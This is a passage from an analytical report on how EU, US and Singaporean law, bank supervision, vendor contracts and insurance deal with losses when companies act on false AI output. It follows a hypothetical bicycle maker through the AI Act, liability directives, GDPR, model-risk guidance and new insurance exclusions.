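The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the examples under point 4(b) include tools that allocate work, determine pay, assess performance or affect termination. Unlike a forecast of Spanish demand, these tools are all used to manage people who already work for the company.

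The Commission cannot add business strategy to the Act's list of high-risk uses on its own. Article 7 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets it add uses only within the list's eight existing areas, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed. Financial loss alone is not enough, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act to cover strategy.

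### Choosing which employees to dismiss

By contrast, if the provider of the tool that ranks employees sells it for selecting people for redundancy, the tool's intended purpose clearly falls under point 4(b).

A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Article 6 excludes systems that profile people from this exception. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects, such as performance at work, by automated means. Because the company's system ranks people by performance, the exception does not apply, even if the company argues that the ranking only prepares for a personnel manager's final choice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification. The company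 would have a much better case for the exception if its tool only sorted personnel files by plant.

Suppose instead that the company sets up a general assistant such as ChatGPT to produce the ranking. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documents, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It is less clear whether a manager who asks the assistant one improvised question about whom to dismiss has changed the system's purpose.

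The table compares the bicycle maker's duties for the two uses, assuming that it buys a ranking tool made for the purpose.

| Duty or penalty | Forecast for Spain | Ranking of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Yes | Yes |
| Have a trained person with authority oversee the system | No | Yes |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using it | No | Yes |
| Keep the system's logs | No | Yes, for at least six months |
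| Explain the decision to an affected person who asks | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine under the AI Act | Depends on national law | €3.6 million |

The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", a category that includes companies with fewer than 750 employees and sales of up to €150 million. This cut the bicycle maker's maximum fine from €15 million to €3.6 million, which is 3% of its sales.

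None of that money would go to the employees. They can complain to the supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of the tool's role in their dismissal, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The explanation would cover only why the company chose them, not why it cut 200 jobs.

The timing may leave them with even less. The Omnibus postponed the rules for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. (The rules for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028, so the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.) The dismissals in autumn 2028 would come after the new date, but if the provider first put the tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, as long as the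 design stays the same. A private company could therefore use a tool from 2026 to rank its employees in 2028 without any of the additional duties in the table.

Older employment law fills part of this gap. A 1998 European directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives and give them the reasons and the proposed selection criteria, whether or not the employer used AI. The representatives could ask what went wrong in Spain, but the directive does not require the company to have sound reasons or to trace its losses to a false figure.

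### Literacy and the duties of model providers

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is the only rule in the Act that clearly covers the bicycle maker's use of AI for strategy. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and specified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level in any individual.

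A short course on invented sources would probably satisfy the duty in Article 4, even if the managers then did not look for the survey. Such general warnings had little effect in the experiments, but the Act requires nothing more practical. Article 4 is also not among the breaches that carry the €15 million or 3% maximum, so each member state decides what penalty, if any, a deployer faces for ignoring it.

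Further duties fall on the provider of the general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform many different tasks. Under the original Article 113 of the European Union's *EU AI Act*, which the Omnibus left unchanged on this point, they have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must:

- keep technical documentation
- describe the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own AI systems
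- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties sets a maximum error rate. A provider could publish a full summary of its training data and still sell a model that invents Spanish surveys. The provider must describe the model's limits to companies that build products with it, but this rule gives the bicycle maker no right to that description because it only uses a finished assistant.

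Systemic risk fits bad strategic advice slightly better, because the Act's definition includes effects on society as a whole that can spread at scale. One failed plant in Spain is far below that level. The argument that bad advice poses a systemic risk would be stronger if thousands of companies received the same bad recommendation from the same few models. The research on fashionable advice suggests this could happen but has not measured any harm from it.

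The Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Office can fine such a provider for breaching any applicable provision, including the literacy duty. National authorities remain responsible for ordinary deployers such as the bicycle maker.

### The Product Liability Directive: injury, property and data

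The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Unlike a regulation, a directive takes effect through national laws that member states must pass. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and software now counts as a product. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

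The bicycle maker cannot claim under it, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. Its 200 former employees are natural persons, but they have not suffered the right kind of damage. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
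- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, list pure economic loss among the kinds of damage that cannot trigger liability by themselves. A job lost because of a bad forecast is pure economic loss. Lost wages count when they follow from a covered injury. If a faulty AI controller in the Spanish plant makes a robot crush a worker's hand, and the worker loses €15,000 in wages, the manufacturer may have to pay that amount in addition to compensation for the injury. An employee in Germany who loses €15,000 because the plant failed gets nothing under the directive.

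An employee who became clinically depressed after the dismissal would have suffered a kind of damage that the law covers, but would still need to show that a defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. It would be hard to persuade a court that an invented sales figure made the model unsafe. The employee would also have to link that figure to the illness, even though the managers' decisions came between them.

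It is also unclear whether a false answer can be a defect. The directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A provider could compare its model to that newspaper, but the comparison is imperfect because the software's function is to produce answers, while a newspaper only carries text that somebody else wrote. Courts will have to settle this for people injured by a model's advice, but it makes no difference to the bicycle maker or to employees who lost only their wages.

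The directive does not affect other claims under national law, such as those for breach of contract or fault. The company can therefore still sue the model's provider under their contract, though such contracts often cap the provider's liability. The employees and the frame supplier have no contract with the provider, so they would need to prove fault. National laws differ on whether carelessness is enough when the only harm is financial. German law generally compensates careless damage to interests such as health and property, but not purely financial loss. French law has no such general exclusion, but the loss must be a direct and certain result of the fault.

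### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Both individuals and companies could have used these rules, and the proposal did not exclude pure economic loss where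 national law compensated it.

The proposal would probably not have helped the frame supplier with the Spanish forecast, because its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the harmful decision. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human decision, so it is no harder to prove than harm without AI. This exclusion would have applied to the bicycle maker's market entry and to nearly every other strategic decision in which managers consult a model. It would also have applied to the ranking of employees if a manager considered the list before choosing. The proposal would have covered the ranking more clearly if the tool had dismissed people automatically.

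The Commission's reasoning is sound on causation. Company records would show that the board relied on the false figure, so nobody would need to inspect the model to prove it. The supplier's main obstacle is that the company and the provider probably owed it no duty of care, and the proposal would not have created one. The proposal's withdrawal therefore matters more to people harmed by automated systems than to people harmed by managers who acted on bad advice.

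### False data about people

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Personal data means information about an identifiable living person. The number of cargo bikes sold in Spain is not personal data, so a company can base a €20 million plan on an invented sales figure without breaching this rule.

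The ranking of employees consists of personal data, so the GDPR applies to it. If the tool records that a mechanic missed 40 days of work instead of 4, and the company dismisses the mechanic as a result, the mechanic can demand a correction and claim compensation for damage that the breach caused, including lost wages. The GDPR is the only instrument here that can give an individual compensation for a purely financial loss from a false output. But the mechanic has to show that the error caused the dismissal, and the company can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. A prediction, such as a 70% chance that the mechanic will resign, is much harder to prove inaccurate than a count of absences.

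The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the tool's list of 200 names might still count as a solely automated decision if a manager approves it after only a glance.

Breaching the GDPR's accuracy rule carries a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the bicycle maker, the maximum is €20 million, more than five times its maximum under the AI Act, although authorities must keep fines proportionate. The Omnibus expressly left the GDPR's rules in place, apart from provisions such as a new permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. The GDPR may therefore be a greater legal risk than the AI Act for a company that ranks its employees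 with an exempt older tool in 2028.

### Colorado draws a similar line

Colorado's current AI law is broadly similar. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the state replaced its 2024 act on 14 May 2026, and the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences "consequential decisions" about individuals, in areas such as employment, lending and housing. It covers a tool that ranks employees for dismissal, but not a market forecast that uses no personal data. To the extent commercially reasonable, the dismissed employees could ask for a review by a person who examines the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Only the attorney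 general can enforce the law, and it gives individuals no new right to sue.

### Should the law regulate strategic use?

The main argument for leaving strategy unregulated is that the company already pays for its mistakes. If €20 million were at stake in the earlier example of repeated checks, instead of €2 million, the first check would be worth €800,000 to the bicycle maker, the second €160,000 and the third €32,000. The fourth would be worth only €6,400, less than its €10,000 cost, so the company should stop after three.

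Other people lose money too. Suppose that 200 dismissed employees each lose €15,000 in income after benefits, the state pays each of them €10,000 in benefits, and suppliers lose €1.5 million in profit. Employees then lose €3 million, the state €2 million and suppliers €1.5 million. Together these outside losses come to €6.5 million, about a quarter of the €26.5 million total. Other suppliers may gain some of what these suppliers lose, and the figures leave out distress and the effect on the town.

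In this example, however, counting the outsiders' losses does not change how much checking is worthwhile, because the fourth check would be worth €8,480 to everyone together, still less than it costs. A company that looked after its own money properly would, in doing so, protect its employees from this error.

The result changes if the company's shareholders have only €1 million of their own money in the business, because creditors would then bear most of the €20 million loss. The first check would be worth €40,000 to the shareholders and the second only €8,000, so they would stop after one, although counting everyone's losses would justify three. The argument that firms bear their own losses is therefore weakest for companies close to insolvency.

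It also assumes that managers act in the company's interest. A chief executive who wants a Spanish plant for prestige may not welcome a check that could stop it, and the company's potential loss gives such a person less reason to be careful than the calculation implies. Few respondents in Deloitte's survey said that anyone was expected to check AI output for the board.

These problems do not show that strategy belongs on the high-risk list. Regulators know no more about Spanish demand than bicycle makers do, and a false figure from a human analyst would have led to the same 200 job losses. The existing high-risk rules are also proving hard to introduce. The Omnibus postponed them partly because technical standards were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already overregulates and that the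 Omnibus only delayed the problem. New duties for every strategic use of a chatbot would add to the compliance burden, and a rule about checking sources would not prevent badly framed questions or flattering advice.

A narrower reform would build on the existing law on collective redundancies. It could require a company that blames a failed strategy for job losses to show workers' representatives the main figures behind that strategy, where they came from and who checked them. This would not restore anyone's job, and the company would need protection for its trade secrets. But managers who knew in 2027 that they might have to produce the Spanish survey in 2028 would have had a personal reason to look for it. The duty should cover figures from people as well as from models, because an invented figure from either can lead to job losses.

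## How bank supervisors treat models that can be wrong

European law does not regulate most of a company's strategic forecasts, but a bank's supervisor may ask how the bank reached a decision. Long before ChatGPT, banks relied on fallible models to predict loan defaults, price bonds and estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. American supervisors have an established procedure for such models. Applying it to a language model shows how far a general rule on model errors could extend.

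### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports", and that harm expressly includes poor strategic decisions. A model can contain an error, or a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as by applying a model built on mortgages to restaurant loans.

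The main safeguard was validation, generally by staff who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the result. They examined whether the design made sense, monitored whether the model still suited current conditions, and compared its estimates with actual outcomes. Banks had to review each model at least once a year, apply the same standards to models they bought, and keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired.

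The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Krafton's head of corporate development had the competence to warn her chief executive against the dismissals but lacked the influence to stop him. Bankers whose bonuses depend on closing a deal may have plenty of influence but little incentive to find fault with the forecast used to justify it.

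### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the OCC's version and its examiners' handbook on the subject.

| | 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods with quantitative output | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
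| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally independent of developers and users | Rigour matters more than where validators sit in the organisation |
| Generative models | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Ignoring the guidance | Banks "should ensure" that their policies follow it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

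The new text keeps effective challenge, but its principles, which run to about a dozen pages, apply only to conventional models. A single footnote calls generative AI and AI agents "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both. Banks must choose controls for them through their own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools are still subject to the general expectations that apply to every bank, but this gives a bank little practical help.

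SR 11-7 would not have fully covered an acquisition memo either, because most of a memo is not a quantitative estimate. But it had a stronger footnote, under which qualitative methods outside its definition of a model "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative AI. As of July 2026, that request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

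Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on such practices and formal criticisms of banks. The OCC (2026) presented the rule as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

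### How a bank tests a credit model

Suppose an American bank with $50 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on a loan within a year. The developers write down its purpose, fit it to past loans and test it on other loans they had set aside. A separate team checks whether the variables make sense and whether a different method gives similar estimates. The bank's model inventory records the model's owner and limits, for example that nobody has tested it on farms.

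A year later, the bank can compare the estimates with the results. If the model gave each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so chance alone would usually produce between 173 and 227 defaults. If 260 borrowers default, the model was probably too optimistic. Defaults cluster in a recession, so the real range is wider, and the validators would have to work out whether the model or the economy was to blame. Even so, the bank has useful evidence within a year and can adjust the estimates, restrict the model's use or rebuild it.

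### An acquisition memo in the same procedure

Suppose the bank is considering buying a smaller rival for $2 billion and has a language model draft the memo for its board. The bank can easily enter the model in an inventory, but testing it is much harder.

The credit model produces one number per loan, while the memo may contain 40 factual claims, a valuation, a list of risks and a recommendation. Validators can check each claim, but they have no complete list of what the memo should have mentioned. If the memo omits that most of the rival's deposits come from a single industry, every claim in it can still be true. Validators could hide known problems in the files of old deals and count how many the resulting memos mention, but this tests only for problems they thought to hide.

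Comparing advice with results is harder still, because a memo has no single correct answer. A sensible purchase can fail for unrelated reasons, and the bank never learns how the deals it rejected would have turned out. Even if every recommendation eventually proved clearly right or wrong, it would take about 190 deals, or almost a century at two deals a year, to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. This assumes the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

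The provider may also update the model after the bank has validated it, which can make the results obsolete. The April guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, and recommends that banks monitor how conventional vendor models perform. With a language model, a bank could negotiate for a fixed version or repeat its tests after each update, but a small test can't reliably detect a rise in errors. If an update doubles the share of false claims from 2% to 4%, a test with 50 claims would find, on average, two errors instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A test with 2,000 claims would find about 80 instead of 40, which is unlikely to be chance. Supervisors could address such updates in the guidance on outside suppliers that they put out for comment in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*,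 2026).

A conventional credit model normally gives the same borrower the same score every time, but a language model can write a different memo each time. Suppose it mentions a serious legal risk in 70% of its drafts. A board that sees one draft has a 30% chance of not hearing about the risk. If drafts are independent, the chance that five drafts all omit it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Comparing drafts is therefore an easy way to find omissions, but it won't reveal a bias that all the drafts share. The bank also has to save the drafts and the request, because an auditor who repeats the request later may get a different memo.

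These problems rule out certifying the model once and then trusting its memos. The bank can still check each memo by rebuilding the valuation with a conventional model, tracing the factual claims to documents, and having people outside the deal team challenge the recommendation. These checks would be far too expensive for a credit model that scores 10,000 loans, but they are practical for a memo that supports a single $2 billion purchase. For rare and costly decisions, a rule could sensibly require a bank to validate the document instead of the model.

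### What examiners now look at

The April guidance excluded generative models, but by June 2026 examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so these materials may reach many small banks for which the federal guidance has little relevance. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). Six people familiar with the matter said that by October banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and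 Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for generative models and agents. The OCC explains in a footnote that it uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, following an executive order. Examiners may consider sixteen topics, including a tool's permitted uses, human control, testing and audit. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because a bad loan is a credit risk whether or not a model recommended it.

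The OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. By its reasoning, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The acquisition memo is hard to place in this comparison because it is an internal draft that could lead to a $2 billion mistake. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that also conflict in this case. The decision is expensive and hard to reverse, which suggests high risk, but the model cannot act and the directors have the final say, which suggests low risk.

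An examiner should give the directors' approval little weight unless the directors have checked something, because people in the puzzle experiments were also free to reject the assistant's wrong answers and mostly followed them.

The framework does address two of the difficulties with the memo. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may adapt validation to tools whose answers vary and to models that vendors update continuously. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" do. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. If a bank made the same statement about its acquisition memo, an examiner would still need to know what the reviewer had checked.

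### Singapore and American brokers

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They cover generative AI and agents as well as older techniques. An institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls, such as testing, human oversight and monitoring.

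Under the MAS approach, the acquisition memo would score high on impact. Its reliance score would depend on what else informed the decision, which is a better question than whether a person signed it. The approach does not solve the problem of testing open-ended advice either, but it would at least put the memo on a list that a supervisor can inspect.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with legal powers over its members, oversees brokers in the United States. In June 2024, it reminded them that its rules apply whatever technology they use, so a firm that lets a model draft messages to clients must supervise those messages as it would an employee's. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warns about hallucinations, such as when a model misinterprets a regulation or gets client or market data wrong. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs,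 record which version of a model they used and when, and have people review the results. These records would let a firm find every document that a faulty version had influenced and help an investigator establish who had seen an error before it caused a loss.

### False figures and exaggerated claims in public statements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what American companies and investment advisers tell investors. Its best-known AI cases concern "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments. The SEC did not have to show that a model had given a wrong answer in either case.

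Suppose that a company sells shares to the American public and its prospectus contains a market figure that a working model invented. If the figure matters to investors, people who bought shares in that offering can generally sue the company without proving that it was careless. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figure. People who buy the shares later on the stock exchange usually have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud, which requires intent or recklessness. They may therefore lose if the company honestly failed to check the figure, even though buyers in the offering could be compensated.

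### Penalties for faulty models

Regulators have punished firms over wrong model output, but the leading cases involve conventional models. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. The bank's investigation found that a spreadsheet behind a new risk model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look safer than they were. In January 2013, the OCC ordered the bank to correct its controls. Its criticisms included how the bank developed and introduced models. The spreadsheet error did not cause the whole loss, since traders chose the positions and managers let them grow.

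Three SEC cases involved investment firms:

| Firm | What went wrong | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg (2011) | Managers hid a coding error that weakened a model's risk controls | $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty |
| Transamerica (2018) | Group companies sold products based on faulty models without confirming that the models worked as promised | $97 million in total |
| Two Sigma (2025) | The firm left known weaknesses open for years, and an employee made unauthorised changes to its models | $90 million in penalties, after repaying $165 million to funds |

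The SEC penalized these firms for their own conduct, not merely because a model was wrong: AXA Rosenberg concealed an error, Transamerica made promises it had not checked, and Two Sigma was slow to fix weaknesses its own staff had reported. Two Sigma's position is the closest to that of a firm using a generative model, because such a firm also knows in advance that its tool has a weakness. If an investment adviser knew that a model invented figures but let it write client recommendations that nobody checked, the SEC could make a similar argument without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

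That argument depends on the duties an adviser owes its clients. The board memo involves no client, so the SEC would have little basis to act on an invented figure in it unless the bank repeated the figure to investors. The bank's supervisor could intervene if the purchase endangered the bank or showed that its controls were unsound, but probably not if a healthy bank had merely overpaid by $200 million.

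## Who bears the loss: insurance exclusions and AI vendors' contracts

Bank supervisors and securities regulators seldom recover the money that a firm loses through its own bad decision. The firm can try to recover it from the model's provider under their contract, or from an insurer, but providers' standard terms and recent changes in insurance policies make both difficult.

### What providers promise business customers

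Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to acknowledge that factual statements in Claude's output may be false and that nobody should rely on them without checking independently. Customers must also pass this warning on to their own users. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and suits their purpose.

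| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that output is accurate | None | None |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Maximum liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| When the maximum does not apply | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |

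OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but a copy saved in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, still excludes liability for indirect losses. In its terms of service for the Copilot assistant, Microsoft also gives no warranty of accuracy and expects users to verify output, according to ConductAtlas, though a business may have a separate contract.

Providers offer more protection against copyright claims, through indemnities, which are promises to pay if someone else sues the customer. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output and to pay any judgment (Lucariello, 2023, *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*). The commitment was still in force in June 2026, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Google Cloud offers to cover claims "like copyright infringement"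 over either the output or the training data. This applies only to services the customer pays for, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Anthropic's indemnity covers intellectual property claims, as does the one in OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026. None of these promises covers a claim that the output was false.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires customers to compensate OpenAI for third parties' claims related to "customer content", which includes the model's replies. If the bicycle maker published a false statement that ChatGPT had written about a rival, and the rival sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the bicycle maker to pay.

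One reason to treat copyright and accuracy differently is that customers cannot inspect the training data, so they can do little about infringement, but they can check a market figure before spending money on it. Another is that providers don't know whether a customer will use an answer in a school quiz or a €50 million acquisition. Although customers can catch errors, only the provider can make the model produce fewer of them. Terms that leave customers with every loss from false output give the provider no direct financial reason to do so, apart from the risk of losing business.

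The same division applies to newer products. OpenAI warns in its terms that output from its financial services product "may be inaccurate" and leaves responsibility for decisions with the user. Customers are also responsible for whatever OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

### A €20 million loss under a €300,000 cap

Suppose the bicycle maker, which lost €20 million in Spain because of an invented sales figure, pays its provider €300,000 a year. Their contract contains no promise about accuracy, excludes lost profits and caps liability at twelve months' fees.

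Because the contract does not promise accurate output, the invented figure is probably not a breach. The company would need another ground, for example that the provider had switched it to a weaker model than the one it had paid for. Even then, it could not claim the profits it had expected from Spain. It could claim only direct losses, such as money wasted on the plant, and only up to the cap:

€300,000 ÷ €20 million = 1.5%

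The company would bear at least €19.7 million of the loss itself, and suing for the rest might not be worthwhile. With a 20% chance of winning the full €300,000, the claim is worth €60,000 on average, which is less than an international arbitration is likely to cost. The cap would cover the whole loss only if the company paid the provider about 67 times as much each year.

A liability cap does not always apply. Many legal systems do not let a company exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and OpenAI's 2025 terms lift the cap for gross negligence. Gross negligence would be hard to prove when every provider's models sometimes hallucinate and the contract warned the customer about it. That warning could also be used against the customer's managers, because a shareholder who sues them can point out that the company had agreed in writing that facts from the model needed checking.

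Providers could offer more protection for a higher price. If 1,000 customers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing €20 million this way, full compensation would cost €20 million a year on average, or €20,000 per customer. That is less than 7% of the bicycle maker's fee, and many firms would pay it. However, full compensation would create two problems that insurers have long dealt with. Customers would have less reason to check anything, and some would blame the model for expansions that failed for other reasons.

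### Which insurance policies might pay

Liability insurance pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. The bicycle maker lost its own money, so its liability policies would not reimburse it. Some other policies cover a firm's own losses. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may pay for the interruption to business when a logistics platform fails. The bicycle maker had no such interruption, because a false sales figure does not stop operations and the Spanish plant worked as planned.

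Other people's claims could fall under three main types of policy:

- Commercial general liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. It would be relevant if a company's chatbot libelled a competitor.
- Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers clients' losses from bad professional work. A consultancy would turn to it if a client sued over a report with invented sources.
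- Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims against the people who run a company, including their legal costs.

D&O insurance is the most important of these for strategic decisions. Suppose a court orders the bicycle maker's managers to pay the company €20 million for failing to check the figure, and their policy limit is €10 million. The insurer pays €10 million, and the managers owe the rest, which they probably don't have. If the managers had checked carefully and won the case, the insurer would still have paid their lawyers.

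Fenwick, a law firm, warns of "classification risk", meaning that cover can depend more on how the claimant words a complaint than on what the AI did. Its paper *The End of 'Silent AI'?* notes that a complaint about a biased hiring tool is likely to count as an employment claim, while one about a software defect may fall under technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover. A firm with several policies may therefore find that none covers a part of the loss it expected one of them to cover.

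### The new exclusions

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses without intending to. The industry calls this "silent AI". Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had introduced a much broader "absolute" exclusion in 2025, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces in full.

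| Exclusion | Policies | Claims excluded |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only defamation and similar wrongs arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
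| Berkley "absolute" | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |

The ISO forms have attracted the most attention, but they make almost no difference to a firm that acts on bad strategic advice, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses. They matter more to a manufacturer whose AI-written safety instructions lead to an injury.

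Berkley's exclusion would directly affect strategic decisions. It applies to AI used "by any person or entity", and it includes a failure to detect content that a third party made with AI. Directors who had not used AI themselves could lose their cover if they relied on a consultant's report containing material that AI had made up. The exclusion also applies to promises made through chatbots, inadequate AI training and statements about the company's AI plans. Because it extends to "alleged" use, even directors who had checked everything might have to pay for their own defence, unless the company paid.

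Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That definition could include a conventional credit model or a route planner. National Law Review expects disputes over it, because the people who sell policies, handle claims and decide lawsuits are rarely AI engineers.

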